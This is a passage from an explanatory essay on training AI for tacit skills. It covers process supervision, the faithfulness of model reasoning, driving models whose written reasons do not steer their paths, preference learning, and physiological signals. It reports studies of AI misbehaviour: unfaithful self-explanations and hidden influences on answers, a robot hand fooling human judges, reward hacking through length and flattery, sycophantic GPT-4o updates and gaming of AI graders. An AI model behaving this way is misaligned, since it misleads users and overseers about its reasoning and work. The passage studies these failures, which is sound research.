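The thesis combines two different problems. An ability may rarely appear in the data, in which case collecting more examples should help. Or it may appear often, but several processes would produce the same behaviour, as in the braking example, and more examples of the same kind will not help. Lifelong learning may be a third problem. If a model stops learning when its training ends, including records of people learning in its training data will not change that.

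To show that these abilities are neglected, Mineault and colleagues used a classification from *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, a book on AI agents by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025). The classification sorts the functions of the human brain into three levels. Level 1 includes vision and language comprehension, level 2 includes planning and logical reasoning, and level 3 includes empathy, self-reflection and cognitive flexibility.

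Mineault and colleagues then collected the 37 benchmarks that companies reported when they launched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had GPT-5.2 list the functions each benchmark tests, and counted only the highest-level function for each benchmark. Almost all the benchmarks stopped at level 2. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer support.

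They also looked for brain recordings that could supply the missing information. In 21 collections of intensive brain imaging, most tasks involved vision or language, which AI already handles well. A survey of the literature and about 12,000 preprints from 2025 showed that neuroscientists do study the other functions, but usually in small, short experiments. The large datasets that might be useful for training do not yet exist.

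### How good is the evidence?

The benchmark survey is partly circular. RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025), which reprints the relevant chapter of the book, shows that the levels describe the state of AI research, with level 1 meaning "well-developed" and level 3 "underexplored". We should therefore expect few benchmarks for level 3 abilities. Mineault and colleagues relabel the levels as levels of capability, but an ability can attract little research and still be easy for a machine. Their survey also covers only the companies' launch documents. Other researchers have tested models on emotional intelligence, for instance, and found that the models outscored people on written questions.

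The classification also puts "reflexive responses" at level 1. According to RealKM, these include a robot arm pulling back when it meets resistance and a car braking automatically just before a collision. Yet the 2024 roadmap that Mineault helped to write used avoiding accidents while driving as one of its original examples of a skill that people find hard to explain.

Avoiding a crash can be simple or complicated. An automatic brake can work from the distance to an obstacle and the speed of approach. A driver facing an oncoming car that drifts across the road must also predict what the other driver will do and choose between braking and steering. But automated cars have become good at avoiding crashes too, so a skill that people cannot explain is not necessarily hard for machines.

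Some of the evidence may also be out of date. The models that failed to build the chess web page date from late 2025. Mineault and colleagues claim that current models overestimate their abilities, but one of the sources they cite is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so only new tests could show which gaps remain. The task-length figures, as the previous section explained, are only weak evidence of missing metacognition.

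### Three ways to recover the process

Mineault and colleagues propose collecting three kinds of data to help models learn *X*. One kind would come from cognitive models, which are explicit theories of how people do a task. A cognitive model fitted to large amounts of ordinary behaviour could produce training examples that include the hidden steps. For example, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described problem-solving as a search through a tree of possible moves, and a program based on that theory can write out the search as well as the answer.

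This works only if the theory contains the right process. In the braking example, a theory that included only the obstacle rule would fit every clear-weather recording perfectly, but if a developer used it to generate thousands of examples of driving in fog, they would all be wrong.

Another proposal is to collect process-tracing data, such as records of eye movements or of people thinking aloud, which give clues to how someone reached a decision. These data are the *Z* of the braking example. Suppose drivers who follow the clear-road rule glance ahead to check how far they can see on 60% of drives, and drivers who follow the obstacle rule do so on 20%. Hundreds of hours of braking data could not change the odds between the two rules, but seeing such a glance on a single drive triples the odds in favour of the clear-road rule.

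The remaining proposal is to record people's brain activity during a task, which would measure the process more directly. Nobody knows how much of this data a model would need. Mineault and colleagues suggest starting with about 500 hours, because neuroscientists have widely reused datasets of that size, and then deciding whether to collect much more. They favour games such as chess and Diplomacy. People will happily play these for long periods, and researchers could use them to collect all three kinds of data.

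Thinking aloud is the cheapest of these methods, and Mineault and colleagues suggest that it can reveal processes that people otherwise can't put into words. That seems too hopeful for many tacit skills. The ball catchers in an earlier section, for example, would have sincerely but wrongly said that their gaze rose and then fell.

### Why checking steps worked in mathematics

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Outcome supervision would reward the pupil for the first answer, while process supervision would catch the mistake.

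In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested process supervision on a large scale. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions that a language model had written to mathematics problems. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answers were right. For each test problem, each reward model scored 1,860 attempts, and the researchers took the one with the highest score. That attempt was correct 78.2% of the time with the model trained on steps, compared with 72.4% with the model trained on final answers.

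The people who labelled steps for process supervision in mathematics did not need to know how anyone had thought of each step. They could check whether a line of algebra followed from the line before even if whoever wrote it had guessed. This training therefore teaches a model to write valid arguments rather than to think as a mathematician does.

Tacit tasks have no such standard, because the same pause can mean annoyance in one coworker and shyness in another. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct steps for most tasks.

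Computers can sometimes replace the people who label reasoning steps. In 2024, Liangchen Luo and colleagues judged each step by how often a model reached the right answer when it continued from there. But this method requires a known right answer, which most social judgements lack. Mineault and colleagues cite the study as evidence that thinking aloud helps to train AI, although the steps were written by a model, not by people thinking aloud.

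### How a model explained its own arithmetic

Even in arithmetic, a correct explanation may not describe what happened. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer. Another calculated the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

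The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had developed its own way of adding. Its explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers, who gave a plausible reason that an outsider could have guessed. A person giving process labels would have marked every step of the explanation correct, and the developer would have learned nothing from them about the calculation.

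In that case the model explained its answer afterwards. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning could affect the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. The answer often changed on some tasks but rarely on others. Written reasoning probably matters most when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it.

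Reasoning can also leave out something that affected the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models became more likely to choose answer "A" after seeing examples in which "A" was always right. The models gave other reasons for their choices and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Even when a model left out the hint, the rest of its reasoning may have been accurate.

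### Reasons written by people who were not driving

Developers have tried to teach driving models to give reasons, which requires examples for the models to learn from. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected reasons for 77 hours of video from cars with human drivers. They paid people online to imagine they were driving instructors, describe what each driver did and say why. In a typical entry, the car moves left "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The dataset, BDD-X, contains about 26,000 such entries.

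The explanations came from annotators, and the drivers never gave their own. Kim and colleagues call these explanations "post-hoc rationalizations" and argue that they still reflect the usual causes of drivers' actions. That is reasonable when the cause is a red light or a stopping bus, but less so when a driver slows down because of something in a pedestrian's posture, which the annotator might miss and the driver might not be able to describe.

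Annotators could often have guessed the reason from the action. When two people described an action identically, their reasons scored 201 for similarity on a standard measure. A reason taken from a different video of the same action still scored 137, so much of the agreement came from the action alone. The annotators also disagreed about what needed explaining. In 28% of the videos that two people annotated, their counts of the driver's actions differed by three or more, although a typical video contained only three or four.

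Kim and colleagues trained one network to drive and another to explain the driving. In one version, they encouraged the explaining network to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network. Human judges accepted 66% of this version's explanations, compared with 64% for a version without that link, a difference of five clips out of 250. The judges could tell whether an explanation was plausible, but not whether it gave the actual reason for the car's action.

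The chipmaker NVIDIA used a more careful method for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a model that writes a short reason and then plans a path. Earlier annotators had often seen the whole video, so they could explain an action by something that happened later. NVIDIA's team picked a moment about half a second before the driver changed speed or direction, and limited the possible causes to what was visible in the preceding two seconds. The annotator, a person or a program, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and recorded only the things that led to it.

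According to NVIDIA, the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version trained only on paths. In simulation, it also left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The labels are better timed than those in BDD-X, but they still record an observer's opinion of why the driver acted.

### Do the words steer the car?

A model can drive better after learning to write reasons, even if the reasons do not guide its driving. Learning to write "slow down for the cyclist" may only teach it to detect cyclists. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, notes that writing out reasons is often too slow for real-time driving. Some models therefore use the same images to produce the text and the path separately, so the path doesn't depend on the text.

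Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of a model with different information and compared how well they planned the next three seconds. These are the scores in simulation, out of 100:

| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, the car's motion and route, and written reasoning | 92.4 |
| Images, and the car's motion and route | 92.6 |
| The car's motion and route only | 92.5 |
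| Images and written reasoning only | 79.2 |
| Everything, but with a contradictory decision inserted into the reasoning | 92.2 |

Removing the reasoning or replacing its conclusion with one from another scene made no difference. The models relied mainly on the car's recent movement, the same shortcut that caused trouble for behavioural cloning. When Song and colleagues mirrored the record of that movement, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right, the planned path switched sides. In every case they inspected, the model still gave correct reasons for going the original way.

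Three seconds of ordinary driving is too easy a task to show whether reasoning helps, since a model that can't see the road scores 92.5. The other cars in the simulation also did not react to the model. Reasoning might help more in an emergency, when the car's recent movement is a poor guide to what it should do next.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four existing models by editing the text each had written, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and letting it plan a path from the new text. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase, to allow for the effect of rewording alone. They then compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

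In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, changing the meaning of the text moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, it moved the path about 3% as far on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved it about 16% as far. These two models apparently needed some text before planning a path, but the meaning of that text had little effect on the path.

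A small response to false text isn't necessarily bad. If someone inserts "the path is clear" while a pedestrian is crossing, the car should rely on its cameras. But if the text has little effect on the driving, a passenger or investigator cannot treat it as an account of why the car acted.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the paths produced by unedited models matched their stated directions. AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5 because it considered only which side the path ended on. If the stated direction was left and the car nudged left within its lane on a road that bends right, the test could count that as a mismatch.

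The driving model AutoVLA nearly always went in the direction its text described, but editing the text hardly changed its path. The most likely explanation is that the text and the path both depended on something else, such as the route instruction. Someone who only compared the text with the driving would have wrongly concluded that the text determined the path.

### Training models to mean what they say

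In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. They compared 200 responses from an NVIDIA model before and after reinforcement learning. Training often improved the path even when the stated reasons stayed the same or got worse.

The researchers then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to check five links: whether the description matched the scene, whether the justification followed from the description, whether the decision followed from the justification, and whether the path matched both the decision and the justification. They rewarded a driving model for passing these checks as well as for planning accurately. When the model was tested on German roads after training on American ones, 61% of its responses passed all five checks, compared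 with 43% for a model rewarded only for accuracy. The average error of its paths was slightly larger, at 4.3 metres instead of 4.2.

Passing the checks does not prove that the reasoning produced the path, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to write a consistent explanation for a path it chose in some other way. A better test is to change the scene and see whether the explanation and the path change together. Foutter's team added fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 images. The model trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in five of the scenes, compared with three for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and all the models failed in more than 90% of the scenes. None had trained on AI-generated images, which may have made the hazards harder to recognise.

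*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for mismatches between the text and the path while the car is moving. The two must first be translated into a common form, because the text refers to things in the scene ("pass the van on the left") while the path is a list of coordinates. Such a monitor could catch a car that announces it will yield and then speeds up, but not a car that yields as announced only because it was already slowing down.

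## Can people supervise by comparing results instead?

Most people cannot do a backflip, and few could describe one precisely enough for a programmer to turn the description into code. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one, which is all a preference comparison requires.

### Teaching a backflip

The best-known early example of supervision by comparison is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody could easily demonstrate with such a body. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

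The robot needed far more practice than anyone could watch, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict the person's choices, and the robot practised against the predictions. Clips of its latest attempts then went back to the person for more comparisons. The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If *r*A and *r*B are the totals for clips A and B, then

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

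This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A 73%, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward.

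The researchers tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the program. On most tasks, simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Results on video games were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the program did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, the program never got past the first level, possibly because clips of a second or two were too confusing to judge.

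The reward model must also be able to represent what the judge noticed. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the same robot to do double backflips with 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it could not count rotations.

### What moved the judge?

A comparison records which clip the judge chose but not why. In a blog post about the backflip work, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The judges rewarded this because they could not see the gap from that angle.

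Written answers offer many more ways to please a judge without doing the task well. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained language models with a reward based only on length and got most of the improvement that a normal reward model produced. The same year, Tom Hosking and colleagues found that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers written in an assertive tone. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed existing human comparisons and found that agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

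Few judges would say they chose an answer because it was long or flattering. They might sincerely say it was more thorough or helpful, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers said the right-hand stockings were better made. A reward model can still learn a preference for length or flattery from the judges' choices, even if they never give it as a reason.

Developers can correct for a bias if they know what it is and can measure it. Suppose answer B deserves 0.5 more reward than answer A, but A is much longer, and the judges' liking for length adds 1 to A's score. A is then ahead by 0.5, so people choose it 62% of the time even though it is worse. If the developer adds a separate term for length to the formula, estimates its effect from many comparisons and then sets it to zero, the predicted preference for A falls to 38%.

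In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues used this kind of correction in AlpacaEval, a test in which one language model judges the answers of others. Before the correction, asking a model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between about 23% and 64%. Afterwards, the range was about 42% to 52%. Research cited in *DesignTaste* (2026) examines other biases of language models that act as judges, which tend to favour answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves.

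Length is easy to correct for because a computer can count words, but the correction may also remove credit that a long answer deserves for being complete. Flattery is harder to measure, and people can't correct for a cue they haven't thought of.

### Beyond the cases the judges saw

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a bad target for training. Christiano and colleagues found this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same rally over and over. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early comparisons. Fresh comparisons help because the judge sees what the program has started doing. Similarly, the expert in Ross and colleagues' work corrected the kart in the situations its own driving had led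 to.

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the problem with a large reward model standing in for the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then had a language model write many answers and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As they chose from more answers, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score changed by roughly

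gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the smaller model's errors catch up. The gain is largest when *d* is α/2β and has disappeared by α/β. A search through many answers finds good ones, but it also finds the ones that the reward model overrates most.

People's ability to judge results can also be overrated. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers about long texts were right, but no better at answering. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery.

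The problem may persist when AI graders replace human judges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion rather than a measurement.

### Can a model learn to judge research ideas?

People who choose between research proposals rely heavily on judgement they find hard to explain, and it may take years to find out whether they chose well. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal received scores from four of them, on a scale of 1 to 5.

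At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterwards, they agreed with people outside the discussion 68% of the time when they felt very confident, but no more often than chance when they did not.

The discussions also revealed reasons for disagreement that the scores didn't show. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. A reward model trained on the original scores would have learned from the misreadings as if they were expert judgement.

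For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% was at the top of the range expected from luck. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been more than a one in three chance that at least one scored above that range. The 92 pairs also reuse just 50 proposals, which makes a high score by luck more likely. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, so it may have had some real ability.

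The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by chance, but the comparison gave people an advantage. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had talked to one another and the models had not. One author replied that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked first.

Part of the gap came from models not following an instruction. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate an attack that nobody had designed a test for. People and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often did when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17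 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probability a model gave by as much as 25 percentage points.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A score a little below 50% could easily be bad luck, or it could come from the mistake about questions, since a model that guessed on the 74 pairs and got all the other 18 wrong would score 40%. The rerun therefore cannot show that the newer models are worse than Fable 5, or that Astra reliably prefers bad ideas. But a model that matched the experts 77% of the time would be unlikely to score below 65% on 92 pairs, so none of the three seems to have reached the human level.

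A larger test would help. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) have collected 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can tell if an idea is methodologically sound. With that many two-way choices, luck would usually move a score by no more than about 3 percentage points.

AI has done useful research when it could measure the results, even though it judges proposals poorly. Anthropic had AI agents develop methods to reduce ten known failures in language models, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to work on the same problem. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers'. Like a driving program that can detect collisions in simulation, the agents could test their ideas by experiment, so they did not have to predict which ones an expert would like.

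### How long did the judge hesitate?

A judge who picks A at once and a judge who hesitates before picking A give the same answer. The reward model can estimate how strong a preference is only from how often people choose each option, and this works badly when nearly everyone agrees. The formula predicts that 98.2% of people will choose the better option when the reward difference is 4, and 99.97% when it is 8. If 20 people judge a pair of each kind, the most likely result for both is 20 to 0.

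The number of comparisons needed to measure a difference to a given precision is proportional to 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of choosing A. Measuring a difference of 4 takes about 14 times as many comparisons as measuring a difference near zero, and measuring a difference of 8 takes about 750 times as many.

Response times can supply the missing information, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses an accumulation model like the ones researchers use for braking. Here the evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward difference, and the judge chooses A when it reaches +½ and B when it reaches −½. This model predicts the same choices as the reward formula, but it also predicts how long they take. Since the average final evidence is the drift rate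 multiplied by the average time,

reward difference = average final evidence / average response time

In the example, the average final evidence is almost the same for both pairs (0.48 and 0.50), but people take about half as long to choose between the second pair. We can therefore use the times to tell apart two preferences that we could not tell apart from the choices.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find a person's favourite option with a limited number of questions. Adding response times consistently improved the results on three sets of real human data, and the times were most informative when preferences were strong. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) worked out how much response times can help when the reward model is simple and linear. The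 error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the model learns from choices alone, but only polynomially, which is much slower, when it also learns from response times. Their experiments with preferences between images supported the theory.

Response times may also help when people want different things. If 70% of people choose A, everyone may mildly prefer A, or 70% may strongly prefer A and 30% may strongly prefer B. People with strong preferences should answer faster. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that a reward model given only a new person's choices cannot always adapt to what that person wants, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

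The calculations assume that judges spend the time deciding. But judges also need time to read, so a long answer can make an easy choice look difficult, and people who label data at home may stop to check their phones. Li and colleagues suggest tracking judges' eyes to find out when they were paying attention. A quick choice also shows only that the preference was strong, and someone may immediately pick an answer because it is flattering.

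## Can gaze, bodily signals and brain activity supply what people cannot say?

A driver who passes a cyclist on a narrow bend may briefly grip the wheel harder without changing the car's path. A recording of the steering would show nothing unusual, and the driver might not mention the tighter grip. But the driver's gaze, pulse and brain activity may all have changed, and a developer could use those changes to learn about parts of the skill that behaviour doesn't reveal.

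In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues call training on such data "brain-informed process supervision". They think brain recordings would be worth collecting if behaviour cannot supply the information at all, or if the recordings supply more information for the same money.

### Extra data during training

A system can use these signals in training and work without them afterwards. In 2009, Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist described a way of learning from privileged information, which is data available only during training. An ordinary training example pairs an input *x* with the right answer *y*. Privileged information adds extra data, *x*\*, to each example. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026) compares the extra data to a teacher's explanations, which students won't have in the exam. For a system learning to drive, *x* could be the camera image, *y*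 the driver's action and *x*\* the driver's pulse.

Vapnik's method builds on the support vector machine, a program that sorts examples into two classes by drawing a boundary with the widest possible margin on either side. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the program gives each example some slack, which is how far that example may intrude into the margin or cross the boundary. The program must estimate the slacks as well as the boundary. If the slacks were known in advance, the program's error would shrink in proportion to 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of examples. It might then need only 100 examples instead of 10,000, according to *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014).

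Nobody knows the slacks in advance, so Vapnik's method, SVM+, estimates them from the extra data:

slack = *w*\* · *x*\* + *b*\*

The program learns *w*\* and *b*\* along with the boundary. For example, if a driver's pulse shows that a moment was confusing, the program can avoid distorting the boundary to fit that moment.

Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, proved that a support vector machine can always reach the same solution as SVM+ if each training example has the right weight. When SVM+ uses a driver's pulse as extra training information, the pulse can usefully change how much each recorded moment counts, but it cannot add anything else.

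In an early experiment with brain scans in 2018, Ruth Fong, Walter Scheirer and David Cox trained a program to recognise objects in photographs that people had viewed in a scanner. They weighted its errors so that misclassifying a photograph carried a larger penalty if the brain activity recorded for that photograph was easy to classify. This made the program more accurate, and it needed no scans after training.

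In theory, brain scans are less promising than a pulse as extra training data. According to *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023), Vapnik and Vashist proved that learning speeds up when the rules linking the extra data to the slacks, which measure how hard each training example is to classify, are simple enough. A pulse reading is one number, but a brain scan contains tens of thousands, so a program may need many examples to learn which of them matter.

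### Where drivers look

Gaze is cheap to record and easy to add to behavioural cloning. A developer can train a model on

loss = copying error + λ × mismatch between the model's attention and the driver's gaze

where the model's attention is how much it relies on each part of the image, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. This could help with causal confusion. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian has probably looked at the pedestrian and not at the brake light on the dashboard, so the model would pay a penalty for relying on the light.

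In 2018, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues found that programs trained to copy people playing Atari games did better if they also learned where the players had looked. Duan's team found a much smaller gain in their driving experiment. In a related experiment described by Mineault and colleagues, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Models trained to rely on the same parts were harder to fool with tiny changes to the image.

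Gaze is an imperfect record of the information drivers use. They seem to notice some of the growth in a vehicle's image while looking away from the road, and they look at billboards irrelevant to their driving. Even a perfect record would not show how a driver used that information. Two drivers may both look straight ahead, though one brakes for obstacles and the other brakes when the clear stretch of road gets too short.

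### Braking before the foot moves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal is noisy, but fast enough to follow an emergency stop. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving* (2011), Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed that a computer could detect a driver's intention to brake before the driver touched the pedal.

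Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) describe the experiment in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that Haufe co-wrote. Eighteen people in a simulator drove at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind a car that braked hard every 20 to 40 seconds. The drivers' brain waves showed an early response to the brake light, then a wave called the P300, which typically follows an important or surprising event, and a slow change that precedes movement. From about 0.2 to 1 second after the brake light came on, a program given brain-wave and leg-muscle data detected emergencies better than one given only pedal data.

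Haufe's team estimated that such a system could start braking about 130 milliseconds sooner, which would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres at that speed. They later found the same pattern of brain activity in 20 people driving a real car on a test track. Nguyen and Chung reported detecting ten drivers' intention to brake with 91% accuracy about 600 milliseconds before the drivers braked (*Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, 2019).

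That accuracy would not be enough on an ordinary road, where emergencies are rare. A detector that checked once a second and wrongly raised the alarm 9% of the time would give a false alarm about every 11 seconds. Another problem, which Blankertz and colleagues point out, is that a driver whose brain is preparing to brake may decide at the last moment to steer instead.

For training a machine, the brain waves recorded in these experiments add little to a record of when the driver pressed the brake pedal. They show slightly earlier that the driver is going to brake, but not how the driver judged the danger. The drivers also knew that the car in front would brake about twice a minute, so the experiments did not capture reactions to a real surprise. A signal would be more useful for training if it also indicated danger when the driver did nothing.

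### Rewarding a calm pulse

The pulse in a fingertip weakens when someone is frightened, because the body diverts blood away from the skin. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used this signal to train a simulated car. The signal can appear without a crash or any visible reaction.

Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. A neural network then learned to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 (most stressed) to 1 (calmest). McDuff and Kapoor used these predictions in reinforcement learning:

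reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

The task reward was for driving fast, travelling far or reaching a goal, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. Suppose λ is 0.25. Driving fast towards a wall, with a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, gives a total of 0.35. Driving slowly in an open space, with a task reward of 0.4 and a predicted pulse of 0.9, gives 0.78.

With a suitable λ, the car learned faster than with the task reward alone, and early in training it generally went longer without crashing. The pulse helped because it gave feedback before a collision, whereas the penalty came only afterwards. When the pulse was the only reward, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

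McDuff and Kapoor also replaced the predicted pulse with a reward for keeping away from the nearest wall. The car did worse, which suggests that the pulse reflected more than distance, perhaps also the danger of turning too fast. But they tried only one formula for distance and did not include speed. A reward based on the time left before hitting the wall might have worked as well as the pulse.

It is also unclear how well the network predicted anyone's pulse. The main results used a network trained on one driver's data. Its typical prediction error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. The network may still have ranked scenes correctly by how stressful they were. McDuff and Kapoor say that the other drivers' networks gave similar results.

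### Penalising a strong brain response

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used brain waves in a similar way. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality but excluded 12 who felt sick or did not engage enough with the task. The other 20 followed a car that braked unexpectedly every few seconds.

The researchers measured the P300, which was larger when people had to brake than when a computer braked for them. Unlike gaze, such brain responses can show that someone has noticed a thing they are not looking at directly. A neural network learned to predict from the scene whether the driver's response would be strong or weak, and was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simulated car then learned by trial and error, with this reward at each step:

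reward = −*p* + δ × gap reward − 100 (if it collides) − ω (if it has almost stopped)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a strong brain response, and the gap reward is for keeping a good following distance. The weights δ and ω set how much the gap and stopping count. The car therefore loses 1 point for each step in a scene that is certain to produce a strong response, and 100 points for a collision. The car needs no brain recordings, because the network supplies *p*.

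Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on emergency braking and on turning left through traffic. They did not report how often the cars crashed, only a score that starts at 1 and falls to 0.6 after one collision. If each attempt ended at the first collision, as their description suggests, the scores imply these crash rates:

| Training method | Braking: score | Braking: implied crashes | Left turn: score | Left turn: implied crashes |
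|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error only | 0.66 | 85% | 0.68 | 80% |
| Copying people, then trial and error | 0.72 | 70% | 0.62 | 95% |
| Trial and error with human comparisons | 0.80 | 50% | 0.71 | 73% |
| Trial and error with brain-wave penalty | 0.84 | 40% | 0.77 | 58% |

The brain-wave penalty gave the best scores, but the car still seems to have crashed in about half of the attempts. Results varied a lot between the five training runs. For braking, the standard deviation was 0.14 with the brain-wave penalty and 0.19 with human comparisons, so the 0.04 difference between their scores could easily be due to chance. The improvement over trial and error alone is more convincing.

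It is harder to tell whether the improvement came from the brain waves. The researchers did not compare their method with a penalty learned from scrambled brain responses, or with a simple penalty for closing in on the car ahead too fast. A strong response also shows only that a driver found a situation surprising or demanding, which can happen when nobody has made a mistake. So a car could avoid the penalty by staying out of difficult situations, without learning how to handle them.

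Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their network works only for the scenario it was trained on. They suggest that larger and more varied recordings could fix this.

### Six people watching *Friends*

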